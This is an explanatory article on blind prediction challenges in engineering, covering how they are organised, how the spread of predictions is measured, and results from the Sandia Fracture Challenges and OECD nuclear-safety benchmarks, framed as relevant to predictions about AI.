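# Blind prediction challenges in engineering: how widely expert predictions spread, and what that implies for predictions about AI

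## What is a blind prediction challenge, and how is the spread of answers measured?

In a blind prediction challenge, several teams of engineers receive the same description of a physical test, calculate what will happen, and submit their answers before seeing the result. The test might be pulling a notched steel plate until it tears, or building an embankment on soft clay and watching it sink. Because all the teams work on the same problem and cannot adjust their answers afterwards, the organiser can measure how far each prediction is from the outcome and how far the predictions are from each other. Ordinary research papers seldom allow the second comparison, because in them one group reports one method.

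Soil engineers were holding blind prediction challenges by the 1970s, and specialists in metal fracture, nuclear safety and fluid flow have since organised their own. The results are relevant to AI because experts now make many predictions about how AI systems will behave in untested conditions. Engineering is one of the few fields in which people have repeatedly collected predictions about untested conditions, run the test and compared the predictions with the outcome.

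### How an exercise runs

The organiser first chooses a test. It should be new, because teams can look up the answer if the shape and loading resemble a standard case. But laboratories must be able to make the specimen, measure it with ordinary instruments and repeat the test without great expense. The specimen also shouldn't buckle or carry hidden stresses from machining, since these would introduce effects that the challenge isn't meant to study.

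Next the organiser defines the quantity of interest, the measurable number that the teams must predict, such as a peak force. A loose definition can make the predictions differ for reasons unrelated to physics. Peng, Nielsen and colleagues (2015) checked for this in *User-Dependent CFD Predictions of a Backward-Facing Step Flow*. They asked teams to use computational fluid dynamics (CFD), the numerical simulation of flowing liquids and gases, to model air entering a deep room through a slot, and to report how far from the end wall the stream attaches to the floor. Of four common ways to locate that point, three agree to within 0.1% and the fourth differs from them by about 2%, so any wider disagreement had to have another cause. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States ran the first Sandia Fracture Challenge, an exercise in predicting how metal tears, in 2012. The organisers defined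 the start of a crack by what a microscope could see on the surface of the plate, but nearly all the cracks started inside the metal, where the microscope could not see them.

The teams receive a packet that usually includes calibration data, which are the results of simpler tests on the same material. They use these data to set up a finite element model, a computer model that divides a solid body into small pieces and solves for the forces and deformation in each. Besides the part's shape, the model needs numbers for how stiff the metal is, how it hardens as it stretches, and how much strain it bears before it breaks. A team adjusts those numbers until the model reproduces the simple tests, then uses them to model the unfamiliar shape. Organisers have to judge how much data to provide. The Sandia organisers aimed for roughly what a working engineer in industry would have, and let the teams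 decide which of the data to use.

Each team submits its best estimate by a fixed deadline, which in Sandia's case was four months after the call. Many exercises also invite uncertainty bounds, which are lower and upper values around that estimate. The laboratory runs the test, or the organiser unseals an existing result. A careful laboratory tests several nominally identical specimens, because a single test cannot show how much results vary between them. The organiser then compares the predictions with the measurements, often identifying teams only by code number so that none has to fear embarrassment.

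Some exercises follow the blind phase with an open phase, in which teams recalculate after the organiser has released all or part of the result. This can help explain why a prediction was wrong. If a team's error disappears once the team learns how the laboratory actually gripped the specimen, the error probably came from missing information. If it disappears only after the team changes its material model, the cause is less certain, because the team may have fitted the model to the known result.

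### Why the teams must not know the answer

Developers usually test a new method on cases whose results they already have, because they could hardly find their mistakes otherwise. But a model of how metal tears contains several numbers that nobody can measure directly, and a developer who can see the measured curve will tend to adjust those numbers until the predicted one matches. The match may come from two wrong assumptions whose errors cancel for that one shape but may not for another. This can happen without dishonesty, because people stop looking for errors once the curves match.

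Knowing the answer also affects the spread. Peng and colleagues supplied no measurements because, they argued, participants who have data to compare with will go back and revise their results, and the organiser may then underestimate how much results vary from user to user. They wanted participants to work like consultants whose client has no measurement to check them against.

A prediction is blind if its author submitted it before seeing either the test result or the other teams' predictions. Blindness depends on what the author knew, which is not quite the same as when the author made the prediction. Soil engineers have had terms for both since Lambe (1973), of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave that year's Rankine Lecture on prediction. Many consider this annual lecture the most prestigious in the field, according to the British Geotechnical Association's *Rankine Lecture*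 page. The "event" in Lambe's scheme is typically the construction of something, such as an embankment or an excavation.

| Class | When the engineer makes the prediction | Does the engineer have measured results? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Before the event | No, none exist yet |
| B | During the event | No |
| B1 | During the event | Yes |
| C | After the event | No |
| C1 | After the event | Yes |

Suppose engineers are asked to predict how far an embankment will have sunk five years after completion. An engineer who answers before construction starts makes a Class A prediction. One who answers halfway through construction, using readings from settlement gauges, makes a B1 prediction. In a C1 prediction, the engineer already knows the settlement and works backwards to the soil properties that would account for it. This is a useful way to learn about the soil, but it is weak evidence that the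 method can predict anything. Class A and Class C predictions can both be blind, but Class A has the practical advantage that there is no result yet to leak, whereas Class C depends on the organiser keeping the result secret.

In a double-blind exercise, the modellers do not know the measurements and the experimenters do not know the predictions. The second condition matters because testing also involves judgement. An experimenter who has seen the predictions might repeat a test that disagrees with them but accept without question one that agrees. Sandia's staff used the term "double-blind" for an in-house exercise that came before the public challenge. *Ductile failure X-prize*, by Boyce, Foulk and colleagues, describes how four teams reported predictions for three problems on the start and growth of cracks in aluminium and stainless steel, and only afterwards compared them with the experiments.

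Sandia issued the problem for the 2012 challenge before running any tests, so nobody, including the experimenters, knew the outcome at that point. The main laboratory worked from the same description of the loading as the teams. A university laboratory later tested three more specimens. It had already seen the earlier measurements and all the predictions, so its tests were not blind to either, but they were still useful for finding out why specimens had behaved differently.

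Peng and colleagues ran their challenge without an experiment. Their 19 teams simulated a flow for which neither the participants nor the organisers had a reference answer, so the challenge could measure how much the teams disagreed but not how wrong they were. The blinding also had a small weakness because the two organisers, Nielsen and Li, led three of the teams. Keeping those teams unaware of the other entries presumably depended on the organisers' own discipline.

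### Spread, error and the other measures

Suppose n teams submit predictions p₁, p₂, … pₙ, with average P, and a laboratory tests several identical specimens, with average result T. The error of team i is its distance from the measured value:

error = pᵢ − T

Engineers often divide this by T to get a percentage. Morgenstern, a soil engineer at the University of Alberta, graded predictions by this percentage in a lecture: excellent if within 5% of the actual value, good within 15%, fair within 25%, poor within 50%, and bad beyond that.

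Bias is an error in the same direction that most of the predictions share. The usual measure is the average error:

bias = P − T

A single prediction far from T can make the average error large, so it also helps to count how many predictions fall above and below T.

Spread is how far the predictions lie from each other, and T plays no part in it. The simplest measure is the range from lowest to highest. The standard deviation s uses all the predictions, and the coefficient of variation divides it by the mean, so that one can compare forces with temperatures:

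s = √[ Σ(pᵢ − P)² / (n − 1) ]

coefficient of variation = s / P

Applying the same two formulas to the repeated tests gives the experimental scatter. If specimens differ by 3% and predictions by 30%, irregularities in the material cannot account for most of the disagreement among the predictions.

Coverage concerns the uncertainty bounds. If team i gives a lower value Lᵢ and an upper value Uᵢ, then

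coverage = (number of teams for which Lᵢ ≤ T ≤ Uᵢ) / (number of teams that gave bounds)

Teams that mean their bounds as 90% intervals, and judge their own uncertainty well, should achieve a coverage of about 90% over many predictions.

These measures can lead to different conclusions, as in this invented example. Five teams predict the force, in kilonewtons (kN), at which a welded steel bracket will break. The laboratory then breaks three brackets, at 78, 80 and 82 kN, so T is 80.

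| Team | Prediction (kN) | Bounds (kN) | Error (kN) | Do the bounds contain 80? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 89 to 105 | +17 | No |
| 2 | 98 | 88 to 108 | +18 | No |
| 3 | 99 | 94 to 104 | +19 | No |
| 4 | 101 | 89 to 113 | +21 | No |
| 5 | 105 | 75 to 135 | +25 | Yes |

The predictions average 100 kN. Their deviations from that average are −3, −2, −1, +1 and +5. The squares of these add up to 40, so the standard deviation is √(40/4), or about 3.2 kN. The coefficient of variation is therefore 3.2%, only slightly more than the 2.5% scatter among the brackets themselves. All five predictions are too high, the bias is 20 kN or 25% of the true strength, and the coverage is one in five. On Morgenstern's scale, three of the predictions are fair and two are poor. A customer who had only the five predictions would have found their agreement reassuring. This could have happened if every team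 calibrated its model on tests of plain steel bars, but the brackets broke at the weld, for which nobody had data.

A short piece of algebra connects the measures. Write each error as (pᵢ − P) + (P − T), square it and average over the teams. The cross term vanishes, because deviations from an average always sum to zero, and what remains is

average squared error = (P − T)² + Σ(pᵢ − P)² / n

The first term is the square of the bias, and the second comes from the spread. For the brackets, the sum is 400 + 8 = 408, so bias accounts for 98% of the squared error. Nobody could have detected that bias by comparing the teams' predictions. If the five predictions had been 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, the coefficient of variation would have been about 20%, six times as large, but the average squared error would have been only 200.

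The spread of predictions sets a minimum for the largest error among them, but no maximum. If one team predicts 60 and another 100, at least one of them is wrong by 20 or more, whatever the test shows. Spread is therefore informative even when no measurement exists. Close agreement among experts, however, doesn't guarantee that their errors are small.

A reported spread can be misleading. With five or ten teams, a single outlier can dominate the standard deviation, and the coefficient of variation becomes meaningless when the mean is close to zero. The spread also depends on what the organiser counted. The 19 teams in the airflow exercise submitted 362 data sets. Most teams tried two or three turbulence models (approximate descriptions of swirling flow), and one tried nine. If every data set counts equally, the team that tried the most models has the most influence on the result.

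### What a challenge cannot show

The teams are volunteers rather than a random sample of the profession. Sandia advertised its challenge on a mechanics weblog and by e-mail. Peng and colleagues invited active research groups in building airflow, of which 22 agreed to take part and 19 delivered results. We don't know whether engineers in commercial practice would have disagreed more or less than these groups.

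An organiser also cannot easily say what caused the disagreement, because the teams choose their own methods and so differ in many respects at once. In the airflow exercise, they chose their own software, turbulence model and conditions at the edges of the room, and their two-dimensional grids ranged from 2,640 to 313,127 cells. If a team with a coarse grid and an unusual turbulence model gives an answer far from the others, its entry alone does not show whether the grid, the model or a mistake was responsible. Morgenstern distinguishes uncertainty about parameters, about models and about people, and in a challenge all three act together. Separating them requires holding the rest constant, as when one team runs the same problem through several programs. One of the 19 teams did this, with three programs. For this reason, Peng and colleagues said they did not intend to find the most reliable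 approach.

A team's ranking in a single challenge is particularly weak evidence of how good its method is. In the scattered set of bracket predictions above, one team's prediction of 80 kN was exactly right. Its method may have been better, or it may have been lucky, since one of five predictions spread between 60 and 100 kN is likely to fall near the middle. A single test cannot distinguish these explanations. Good results on several different problems would be much stronger evidence.

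A challenge also differs from the work that engineers do for clients. On a large excavation, engineers install instruments, compare the readings with their calculations as digging proceeds, and change the design if the ground moves more than expected. They rely on a series of B1 predictions, which a blind challenge does not allow. But a blind challenge also excludes the poor supervision and failures of communication on site that Morgenstern counts among the major causes of failure in the ground. The error in a blind challenge therefore measures how well people calculate from a written description, and the risk that a finished structure fails could be higher or lower than that error suggests.

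## How far apart were the predictions in the Sandia Fracture Challenges?

Sandia has run its challenge four times, on rolled steel, titanium, 3D-printed steel and aluminium. The second round gives the clearest measure of spread. When laboratories slowly pulled titanium specimens apart, the peak forces they measured had a coefficient of variation of 0.7%. Thirteen teams' predictions of that force had a coefficient of variation of 7%, and their average was 11% too high. Predictions of how far the specimen would open before it tore were about three times as spread out as the force predictions.

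All four rounds involved ductile metals, which stretch a lot before they break. When a machine pulls on a ductile plate, the plate first stretches elastically, meaning it would spring back if released. Then it deforms permanently, or plastically, and usually hardens as it does. Eventually one spot thins faster than the rest, tiny voids inside it grow and join, and a crack appears. A simulation has to model these stages in order, so an error at one stage carries over to the next. Teams therefore tended to predict early events better than late ones.

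### 2012: a steel plate with a notch and three holes

The first specimen was a flat plate of stainless steel about 3 mm thick. Sandia chose an alloy, 15-5 PH, that most participants were unlikely to know. A blunt notch ran in from one edge, and three small holes lay around its tip, each about one plate thickness away. The organisers labelled the notch A, the holes B, C and D, and the far edge E. A machine held the plate by two pins, one on each side of the notch, and slowly pulled the pins apart.

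Hole C lay straight ahead of the notch and hole D off to one side. A crack from A to C would form mainly in tension, as the metal on either side pulled apart. A crack from A to D would form mainly in shear, as the two sides slid past each other. Simulations often have trouble predicting which kind of crack will form first, and Sandia placed the holes so that it would be close.

The teams received a drawing of the plate, photographs of the metal's grain structure, a record of its heat treatment, and results from two kinds of test. Four were ordinary tensile tests, in which a machine stretches a plain bar until it breaks, and three used specimens that already had a sharp crack in them. The teams received no shear test results. Sandia asked them to predict the path of the crack, written as a string of letters. It also asked for the force on the plate and the crack opening displacement, which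 is how far the mouth of the notch has widened, both when the first crack started and when a crack started again from the first hole it had reached. Teams also submitted a curve of force against opening for the whole test.

Thirteen teams from 22 institutions took part. Some made simple engineering calculations, and others built elaborate simulations, one of which had about two million elements.

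The test plates were nominally identical and came from the same sheet of steel, but they cracked along two different paths. At the main laboratory, nine of ten plates cracked along A–D–C–E and one along A–C–E. Two of three plates at a second Sandia laboratory cracked along A–D–C–E, as did one of three in later tests at the University of Texas at Austin. In total, 12 plates cracked along A–D–C–E and four along A–C–E. The opening at which the first crack started differed greatly between the two paths. In the main laboratory, it averaged 2.42 mm for the nine A–D–C–E plates and was 3.54 mm, almost 50% more, for the A–C–E plate.

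The shape of the plates explains the two crack paths better than the grips do. The main laboratory had coupled its specimens rigidly to the machine, so the Texas group used joints that could swivel at both ends, but it still saw both paths. Nearly all the notches were wider than the drawing allowed, and in most plates this left too little metal between the notch and hole D. In the drawing, the gap from the notch to D is two-thirds of the gap from the notch to C. Of the 13 plates that the laboratories measured before testing, the ten that cracked towards D had a ratio between 2.2% and 5.4% too small, while the three that cracked towards C had a ratio within 2% of the drawing. In *The Sandia Fracture Challenge*, a set of slides on the first three rounds, Kramer, Boyce and colleagues (2019) also attribute the two paths to critical holes lying slightly outside the machining tolerance of 0.05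 mm.

Thirteen plates are a small sample, but the two groups don't overlap. In at least one simulation, a small change also switched the outcome. L. Xue, who entered alone from the oilfield company Schlumberger, raised a single material parameter, the strain at which the metal fails, from 2.1 to 2.2, which sent the crack to C instead of D. The teams could not have known about the wide notches, since they had only the drawing and its tolerances. They could have tried different dimensions within those tolerances, but none did for the blind predictions.

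This makes it hard to say which path a team should have predicted. Boyce, Kramer and colleagues (2016) concluded in *The second Sandia Fracture Challenge* that, in the first round, the one plate in the main laboratory that cracked differently from the rest had shown the nominal response, meaning the response expected from the drawing. A–C–E was therefore the correct prediction for the plate as drawn, although most of the actual plates followed A–D–C–E. Sandia accepted both paths and compared each team's numbers with measurements from the plates that had followed the path the team predicted.

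By this rule, all 13 teams got the path right. The rule was a sensible response to a manufacturing fault, but it was lenient, because anyone relying on a particular plate needs to know which way that plate will crack. It also left only three plates to compare with the A–C–E predictions, two of them from the Texas group's non-blind tests.

| Quantity | Range in the main laboratory's nine A–D–C–E plates | Teams within the scatter for their own path |
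|---|---|---|
| Force at first crack | 8,127 to 8,416 N | Nearly all of the 13 |
| Opening at first crack | 1.98 to 2.78 mm | A few |
| Force at second crack | 5,589 to 7,359 N | 7 |
| Opening at second crack | 2.08 to 3.17 mm | 1 |

The ranges in the table are for the moment when the force suddenly dropped, usually with an audible pop. Most of the cracks reached the surface only after the notch had opened by another 0.2 to 0.35 mm. The question had defined a crack by what a microscope could see, so Sandia also counted this later moment, which made its scoring ranges wider than those in the table.

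Success in predicting the force at first cracking is weaker evidence of skill than it looks. Shortly before the first crack, the curve of force against opening is almost flat, so the notch can widen considerably while the force barely changes. A team could be badly wrong about when the plate would crack and still give nearly the right force. The same mistake would make its predicted opening badly wrong, which is why only a few teams predicted the opening accurately. By the second crack, errors from every earlier stage had added up.

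Only Xue's entry had numbers consistently within the scatter. In the tests, the force stayed at roughly 5,500 N while the notch opened from about 4 to 6 mm, but Xue's simulation didn't reproduce the full length of this plateau. A team from the University of Texas followed the curve to the end of the plateau but got the opening at the second crack wrong. Across all the entries, the predicted curves covered a much broader band than the measured ones, even though the two crack paths made the measured band unusually broad. Part of the spread in the predictions arose because one team mistakenly submitted times in seconds instead of displacements.

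### 2014: a titanium sheet at two speeds

For the second round, Boyce and colleagues responded to these problems by giving the teams measured dimensions of the specimens as well as the drawing, and by replacing the tests on sharply cracked specimens with shear tests. The material was Ti-6Al-4V, a titanium alloy common in aircraft. The specimen was an S-shaped piece of sheet with two slots, A and B, cut in from opposite sides, and three holes, C, D and E, between and around them. As before, the designers wanted failure in tension and failure in shear to be about equally likely.

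They also added a new difficulty by having the laboratories pull some specimens at 0.0254 mm per second and others a thousand times faster, so that the faster tests broke the metal in about a tenth of a second. Permanent deformation heats metal, and in a fast test the heat has little time to escape. A sensor on the strip of metal where the specimens usually broke recorded a rise of less than 10 °C in a slow test and more than 45 °C in a fast one. Hot metal is softer, so a team that ignored the heating could expect to do worse at the higher speed.

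The teams had about five months and received data from 18 tensile tests and eight shear tests, divided between the two speeds. The shear data were awkward to use because the specimens had slipped in their grips and the fixture had bent slightly, so Sandia supplied additional measurements to let teams correct for this. Sandia asked the teams to predict the crack path, the peak force, the force when the first slot had opened by 1, 2 and 3 mm, and the opening when the force had fallen 10% and 70% below its peak.

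Nobody could check the answers to the last of these questions, because the crack burst through so suddenly that the gauges fell off while the force was still above 90% of its peak. Boyce and colleagues replaced it with a question about the force and the opening when the sudden crack began. They read each team's prediction off the curves it had already submitted, so the predictions were still blind, although the organisers chose the new question after seeing the tests.

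Two Sandia laboratories tested 19 specimens, 11 slowly and eight fast. Eighteen cracked along B–D–E–A and one slow specimen cracked along A–C–F. This time Boyce and colleagues treated the exception as an anomaly. It was more warped than the others and its fracture surface looked unusual, though they could not show that the warping had caused the different path. Their decision deserves some suspicion, because the odd plate in 2012 had turned out to be the one closest to the drawing. But it makes little difference to the comparison of forces, because the specimen's peak force of 19,610 N was well within the range of the others.

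The table compares the test results with the teams' best estimates, using the individual values that Boyce and colleagues list. It leaves out the anomalous specimen and Team L, one of the 14 teams. For the opening, it includes only the teams that predicted a sudden crack along B–D–E–A (eight at the slow speed and nine at the fast speed).

| Quantity | Range of tests | Coefficient of variation of tests | Range of predictions | Coefficient of variation of predictions |
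|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak force, slow | 19,410 to 19,870 N | 0.7% | 19,320 to 24,231 N | 7% |
| Peak force, fast | 20,317 to 20,660 N | 0.6% | 20,310 to 33,600 N | 15% |
| Opening at sudden crack, slow | 2.48 to 3.36 mm | 8% | 2.1 to 5.1 mm | 23% |
| Opening at sudden crack, fast | 2.28 to 2.54 mm | 4% | 1.9 to 5.1 mm | 29% |

At the slow speed, none of the 13 predicted peak forces fell within the measured range. One was slightly below it and 12 were above it, the highest by more than a fifth. At the fast speed, one prediction fell within the range. The coefficient of variation was larger at the fast speed mostly because Team A predicted 33,600 N, 64% above the measured average. Without that prediction, it is about 6%, close to the slow-speed value. A fair summary of the spread in predicted peak force is therefore 6 or 7%, about ten times the experimental scatter.

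Team L predicted 1,973 N for the slow test and 2,088 N for the fast one, about a tenth of the measured values. It had read the force at a single point on the edge of its model instead of adding up the forces at all the points, and noticed only after the comparison with the experiments. Leaving the entry out makes sense if the aim is to measure how much the teams' modelling differed. But a client who had hired only Team L would have received the wrong number, and nothing revealed the error during the blind phase. Including the entry raises the coefficient of variation for the slow test from 7% to 27%. It also brings the average prediction closer to the measured value, from 11% above it to 4% above it, because Team L's very large underestimate offsets a dozen moderate overestimates.

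Ten of the 14 teams predicted B–D–E–A at both speeds. Teams C and G predicted A–C–F at both speeds, Team N predicted it only at the slow speed, and Team F expected cracks along both paths. Under the lenient marking rule of 2012, three of these four teams would have counted as right for the slow tests, because one slow specimen cracked along A–C–F. The second round's score on the crack path, ten out of 14, was therefore lower than the first round's perfect score partly because the marking was stricter.

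Boyce and colleagues also counted how many teams had correctly predicted the deformation of the sheet up to the peak force, and found that seven of the 14 had. They allowed a margin of 10% on either side of the measured range, which they call "somewhat arbitrary". The margin is generous for tests whose peak forces differed by only about 2%, but a slightly narrower one would have excluded Team N, whose prediction of 22,722 N for the fast test was only about 4 N below the upper limit. The other seven teams were already outside the margin when the slot had opened by 1 mm, well before anything broke. Six of them had made the specimen too stiff, most often because of how they had modelled the pins that held it.

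Five of the seven qualifying teams also predicted the right crack path at both speeds. Four of those five predicted the force at which the sudden crack began. None of the four predicted the opening correctly at both speeds, so no team succeeded on every measure.

Most teams overestimated the peak force the titanium would carry, and seven of the eight that predicted a sudden crack along the right path overestimated how far the metal would open for at least one of the speeds. Overestimates like these are dangerous in a real part, because a designer would think the part stronger than it is.

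### 2016–17: a 3D-printed steel bar

Sandia issued the third problem on 15 December 2016, with a deadline of 15 July 2017. *The third Sandia fracture challenge* (Kramer, Boyce and colleagues, 2019) describes the specimen as a small steel bar with a middle section 10 mm long, 6 mm wide and 4 mm thick. A hole went through it and met two angled channels. Further down, two curved channels led into a spherical cavity inside the metal. Conventional machining could not have produced this shape. A commercial supplier printed it, using a laser to melt steel powder one thin layer at a time.

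Printed metal has problems that rolled metal mostly lacks: pores where the powder has not fused properly, rough surfaces, and sometimes stresses locked in by uneven cooling. Sandia therefore gave the teams far more data than before: 56 tensile tests, 23 tests on notched bars, X-ray scans of the challenge specimens and a map of the grains in one of them. When Sandia issued the problem, the laboratories had already tested the specimens but had not yet processed the measurements. Testing first lets an organiser discover a second crack path before the teams start their predictions.

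The questions were also more demanding. Teams had to predict the force at four stages of stretching and the local strain at several points and along four lines on the surface. Strain is the amount of stretching relative to the original length. The laboratories measured it with pairs of cameras that tracked a pattern of paint speckles as the metal deformed, so they could check whether a simulation that predicted the force correctly also predicted correctly where the metal deformed.

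Sandia received 21 predictions from 14 institutions, but not all of them were independent. Seven came from a class at the University of Utah, where three professors used the challenge to compare three deliberately different modelling approaches. The Utah groups shared some information. Counting each of the three Utah approaches once would reduce the total to 17. Sandia itself supplied four predictions, from teams that did not exchange information.

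The printed bars behaved more consistently than the organisers had expected. All 19 specimens broke in the same area, beside the through-hole, and their peak forces ranged only from 8,152 to 8,370 N. All 21 predictions had the right crack path. Most of the predicted peak forces were within 5% of the measured average, and all were within 30%. But because the measured forces were so close together, only two of the 21 best estimates, from Teams B and K, fell between their 20th and 80th percentiles. Eight estimates were above that range and 11 were below it.

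Two teams, B and Q, predicted force-displacement curves that stayed entirely within the experimental bounds. The other teams' curves mostly followed the measured one while the bar was stretching, then diverged from it once the metal began to tear. After 1 mm of stretching, the predicted forces ranged from almost nothing to about 9,000 N, while the tests averaged 6,538 N. Most teams predicted failure too early, whereas teams in 2014 tended to predict it too late.

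Predictions of local strain were much worse than predictions of force. Early in the test, when the bar was still elastic, the strain predictions were often wrong by orders of magnitude. At one of the measured points, the surface was slightly compressed even though the machine was pulling on the bar, possibly because the metal over the internal cavity was bending inwards. No team's original prediction showed compression there, but this should not count for much, because these early strains were so small that they were close to the noise of the cameras. Agreement improved as the strains grew. Even so, Teams B and Q, which predicted the force curve correctly, did not necessarily match the measured strains, and some teams that did better on strain had the wrong force curve. When a team gets the total force right and the local deformation wrong, some of its errors have probably cancelled out.

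Kramer and colleagues regard the predictions as better overall than those of the earlier rounds, but the unanimous answer on the crack path may also reflect an easier question. Sandia had designed the specimens for the first two rounds so that two kinds of failure would compete. In the printed bar, the stress was highest around the through-hole, and every specimen broke there. The pores might have made the outcome unpredictable, but they had little influence on the overall behaviour because, according to the 2019 slides by Kramer and colleagues, the large holes and cavities outweighed them. The pores did affect exactly where a crack started and how it wandered, but Sandia didn't ask for the path in that much detail.

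The same slides describe a new Structural Reliability Partnership, intended to share data and set joint challenge problems. Its pilot partners were Sandia, the University of Texas at Austin and the oil company ExxonMobil. After a workshop in August 2017, the partnership began with the reliability of 3D-printed parts and the way hydrogen promotes cracking in pipeline welds.

### 2023: punching through aluminium

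Kramer, Ivanoff and colleagues reported the fourth challenge at a conference in June 2023, in *The Fourth Sandia Fracture Challenge*. It was smaller than the earlier challenges and open only to analysts inside Sandia. Five teams entered, some with incomplete predictions. The analysts and experimenters were also less strictly separated than before. The teams saw the problem first and then negotiated with the laboratory over which calibration tests it had the resources to run.

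The laboratory used a drop table to drive a metal punch into an aluminium structure, instead of slowly pulling a specimen apart. It used two punches, a cone and a cylinder. The teams mainly had to predict the critical puncture velocity, the lowest speed at which the punch makes a crack through the full thickness of the metal. They also had to predict how the metal would fail. A punch can knock out a plug, as an office hole punch does with paper, or split the metal into petals that fold back around the hole.

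The blind phase used one aluminium alloy, 2024-T351. One team correctly predicted that the cylinder would knock out a plug. Two correctly predicted the mixture of plug and petals that the cone produced. All the teams underestimated the extent of the damage.

The predicted speeds varied widely, but all were of the right order of magnitude, and the best had an error of about 20 to 30%. For the cylinder, some predictions were too high and others too low. For the cone, all were too low, so no weighted average of them could have matched the measured speed. The errors in energy are larger, because the punch's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed. A prediction that is 25% too low in speed is 44% too low in energy.

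These results were much worse than the best ones in the earlier rounds, which Kramer and colleagues attribute to fracture models being less mature for shear than for tension. The initial calibration tests had mostly stretched the aluminium, while the punches broke it mainly in shear. Only five teams took part, all from one laboratory, so it is hard to know how far the result would apply to the wider profession. The two-page conference paper doesn't list the individual speeds, so we can't calculate a coefficient of variation to compare with those from the titanium sheet.

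In the open phase that followed, the laboratory added shear and impact tests, and the teams could revise their first predictions and attempt the conical punch on a second alloy, 6061-T6. Three teams tried and two submitted answers. One of them reduced its error to 3%, but it had already seen the original results. On the second alloy, one team correctly predicted the combination of plug and petals, but the predicted speeds for the cone were again too low.

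## What did the blind benchmarks in nuclear safety find?

Engineers can't break nuclear reactors to see how they fail, as Sandia did with 19 titanium specimens, so judgements about reactor safety rest heavily on calculation. Nuclear engineers have therefore run their own blind prediction challenges, which they call blind benchmarks, and their predictions have differed widely. In one benchmark, 19 teams calculated how quickly a rising jet of gas would break up a layer of helium at the top of a tank. The organisers judged only one of the 19 simulations acceptable. In another, published in 2025, teams predicted when rising water would cool a bundle of hot rods. For one test, their answers ranged from about 100 seconds too early to about 300 seconds too late.

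### Testing accidents at small scale

In the nuclear accidents that matter most, a reactor loses its cooling water or its core melts. Engineers can't stage these accidents in a working power station, so they build test facilities that reproduce part of the station. They use electric heater rods instead of nuclear fuel, and helium instead of hydrogen because helium is also very light but doesn't burn. Engineers check their computer models against these tests and then use the models to calculate what would happen in a full-size reactor.

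PKL, a test facility in Erlangen, Germany, imitated a large pressurised water reactor at a smaller scale. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Progress in NEA working group analysis of experiment on multiple steam generator* (2025), its scaling preserved the natural circulation of the coolant and the pressure due to the height of the water. But a small model cannot preserve every property of a large reactor, so a program that predicts the small test correctly may still be wrong about the reactor.

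Sandia has used scale models to study the containment, the steel or concrete building that should hold in radioactive gas if other defences fail. Clauss describes a one-sixth-scale reinforced concrete model that Sandia pressurised in steps until it failed. More than 1,000 instrument channels recorded the model's response at 37 pressure levels. Ten organisations in Europe and the United States had calculated that response beforehand. For a later one-quarter-scale model, in which taut steel cables called tendons squeezed the concrete, 17 organisations agreed to make predictions. *Pretest Round Robin Analysis of a Prestressed Concrete Containment Vessel Model* (Luk, 2000) compiles them. Both sets were Class A predictions in Lambe's scheme because they were made before the tests. Several tendons snapped one after another only shortly before the later model burst.

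The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body with 34 member countries, organises many of the field's blind benchmarks. Most concern the flow of water, steam and gas, though one, IRIS, concerned missiles striking concrete slabs. The NEA's *Computational Fluid Dynamics (CFD) in Nuclear Reactor Safety (NRS)* page lists reports on six blind CFD benchmarks, including GEMIX, which also asked teams to estimate their uncertainty.

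The NEA also runs larger exercises called International Standard Problems. In February 2025, participants from 14 countries discussed their blind predictions for a PKL test that combined a broken steam pipe with several ruptured tubes in a steam generator, according to *ETHC Newsletter 4* (2025) from SNETP, a European nuclear research platform. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Progress in the ASNR COAL reflooding experiments* (2025) describes a June 2025 meeting where other teams presented blind calculations of how water cools swollen fuel rods. A new benchmark on mixing in a pipe junction reached its final workshop in June 2026, according to the agency's *Strengthening computational fluid dynamics for nuclear reactor safety* (2026).

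The helium exercise shows how the NEA recruits teams and keeps the results secret. The organisers invited more than 750 people, and 49 registered. Each received drawings of the vessel, the properties of the gases and the starting conditions, and had ten months to submit a prediction. The Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) in Switzerland had already run the test, so these were Class C predictions. PSI withheld the measurements until five days after the deadline. The organisers promised anonymity, gave the measurements only to teams that had submitted a prediction, and did not let anyone withdraw a prediction afterwards.

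Only 19 of the 49 registered teams submitted a prediction. Two earlier NEA benchmarks had similar dropout rates, with 29 predictions from at least 65 registrations and 25 from 48. We don't know why the other teams dropped out. If some gave up because their simulations were going badly, the submitted predictions are less spread out than they would have been if every team had submitted one.

### A jet and a layer of helium

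When a reactor core overheats badly, it produces hydrogen, which can collect at the top of the containment and form an explosive mixture. The 2011 Fukushima accident renewed interest in this danger. A rising plume of gas may mix the hydrogen layer with the air beneath it, and safety analysts want to know how long that takes.

PSI imitated this in 2013 in PANDA, its large containment test facility. It filled the lower part of a vessel about 8 m tall and 4 m wide with air, and the top with a mixture containing up to 37% helium. A vertical pipe, slightly off centre, then blew in air with about 13% helium for two hours. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Nuclear Energy Agency–Paul Scherrer Institut Computation Fluid Dynamics Benchmark Exercise* (2016) describes the test and ranks the predictions.

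This jet was lighter than the air around it but heavier than the layer above. It rose into the layer, slowed and stopped. The gas then sank back in a ring around the rising jet and carried some of the helium down with it. The bottom of the layer slowly rose until the whole vessel contained roughly the same mixture. PSI ran the test three times to check that it was repeatable. The organisers had deliberately left out steam, which would have added condensation to the problem.

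The most important quantity was the time at which the helium content fell below 20% at each of ten heights above the pipe. This happened after 373 seconds at the first point and after 4,597 seconds, or about 77 minutes, at the last. The instrument took a reading at each point only every 226 seconds, so the true times could have been up to that much earlier.

Of the 18 teams that submitted these times, one predicted the whole process accurately. Five predicted a much slower breakup of the layer than actually occurred, and in three of their simulations the helium at the highest point was still above 20% after two hours or more. The other 12 predicted that the gas would mix faster than it did, by varying amounts.

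The organisers scored each team by its average error over the ten heights, with penalties for incomplete results:

score = Σ|predicted time − measured time| / number of heights

The teams' average errors ranged from 132 to 8,922 seconds, with a median of about 540 seconds. The largest was about twice as long as the layer took to erode from the first point to the last. Three teams had average errors below 226 seconds, the gap between readings, and six had average errors of less than a tenth of the erosion time.

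One of those three teams got the best score, 132 seconds, by coincidence. Its helium curves had the wrong slopes but crossed 20% at about the right times. It also predicted that helium would reach the bottom of the vessel thousands of seconds too early. The team with the second-best score, 142 seconds, also got most of its other predictions right. It used the same version of the same program as the first team, the same turbulence model and almost the same number of cells (1.26 million against 1.20 million), but it set stricter limits on numerical error and used more precise arithmetic. The organisers could not tell whether this explained the difference in results.

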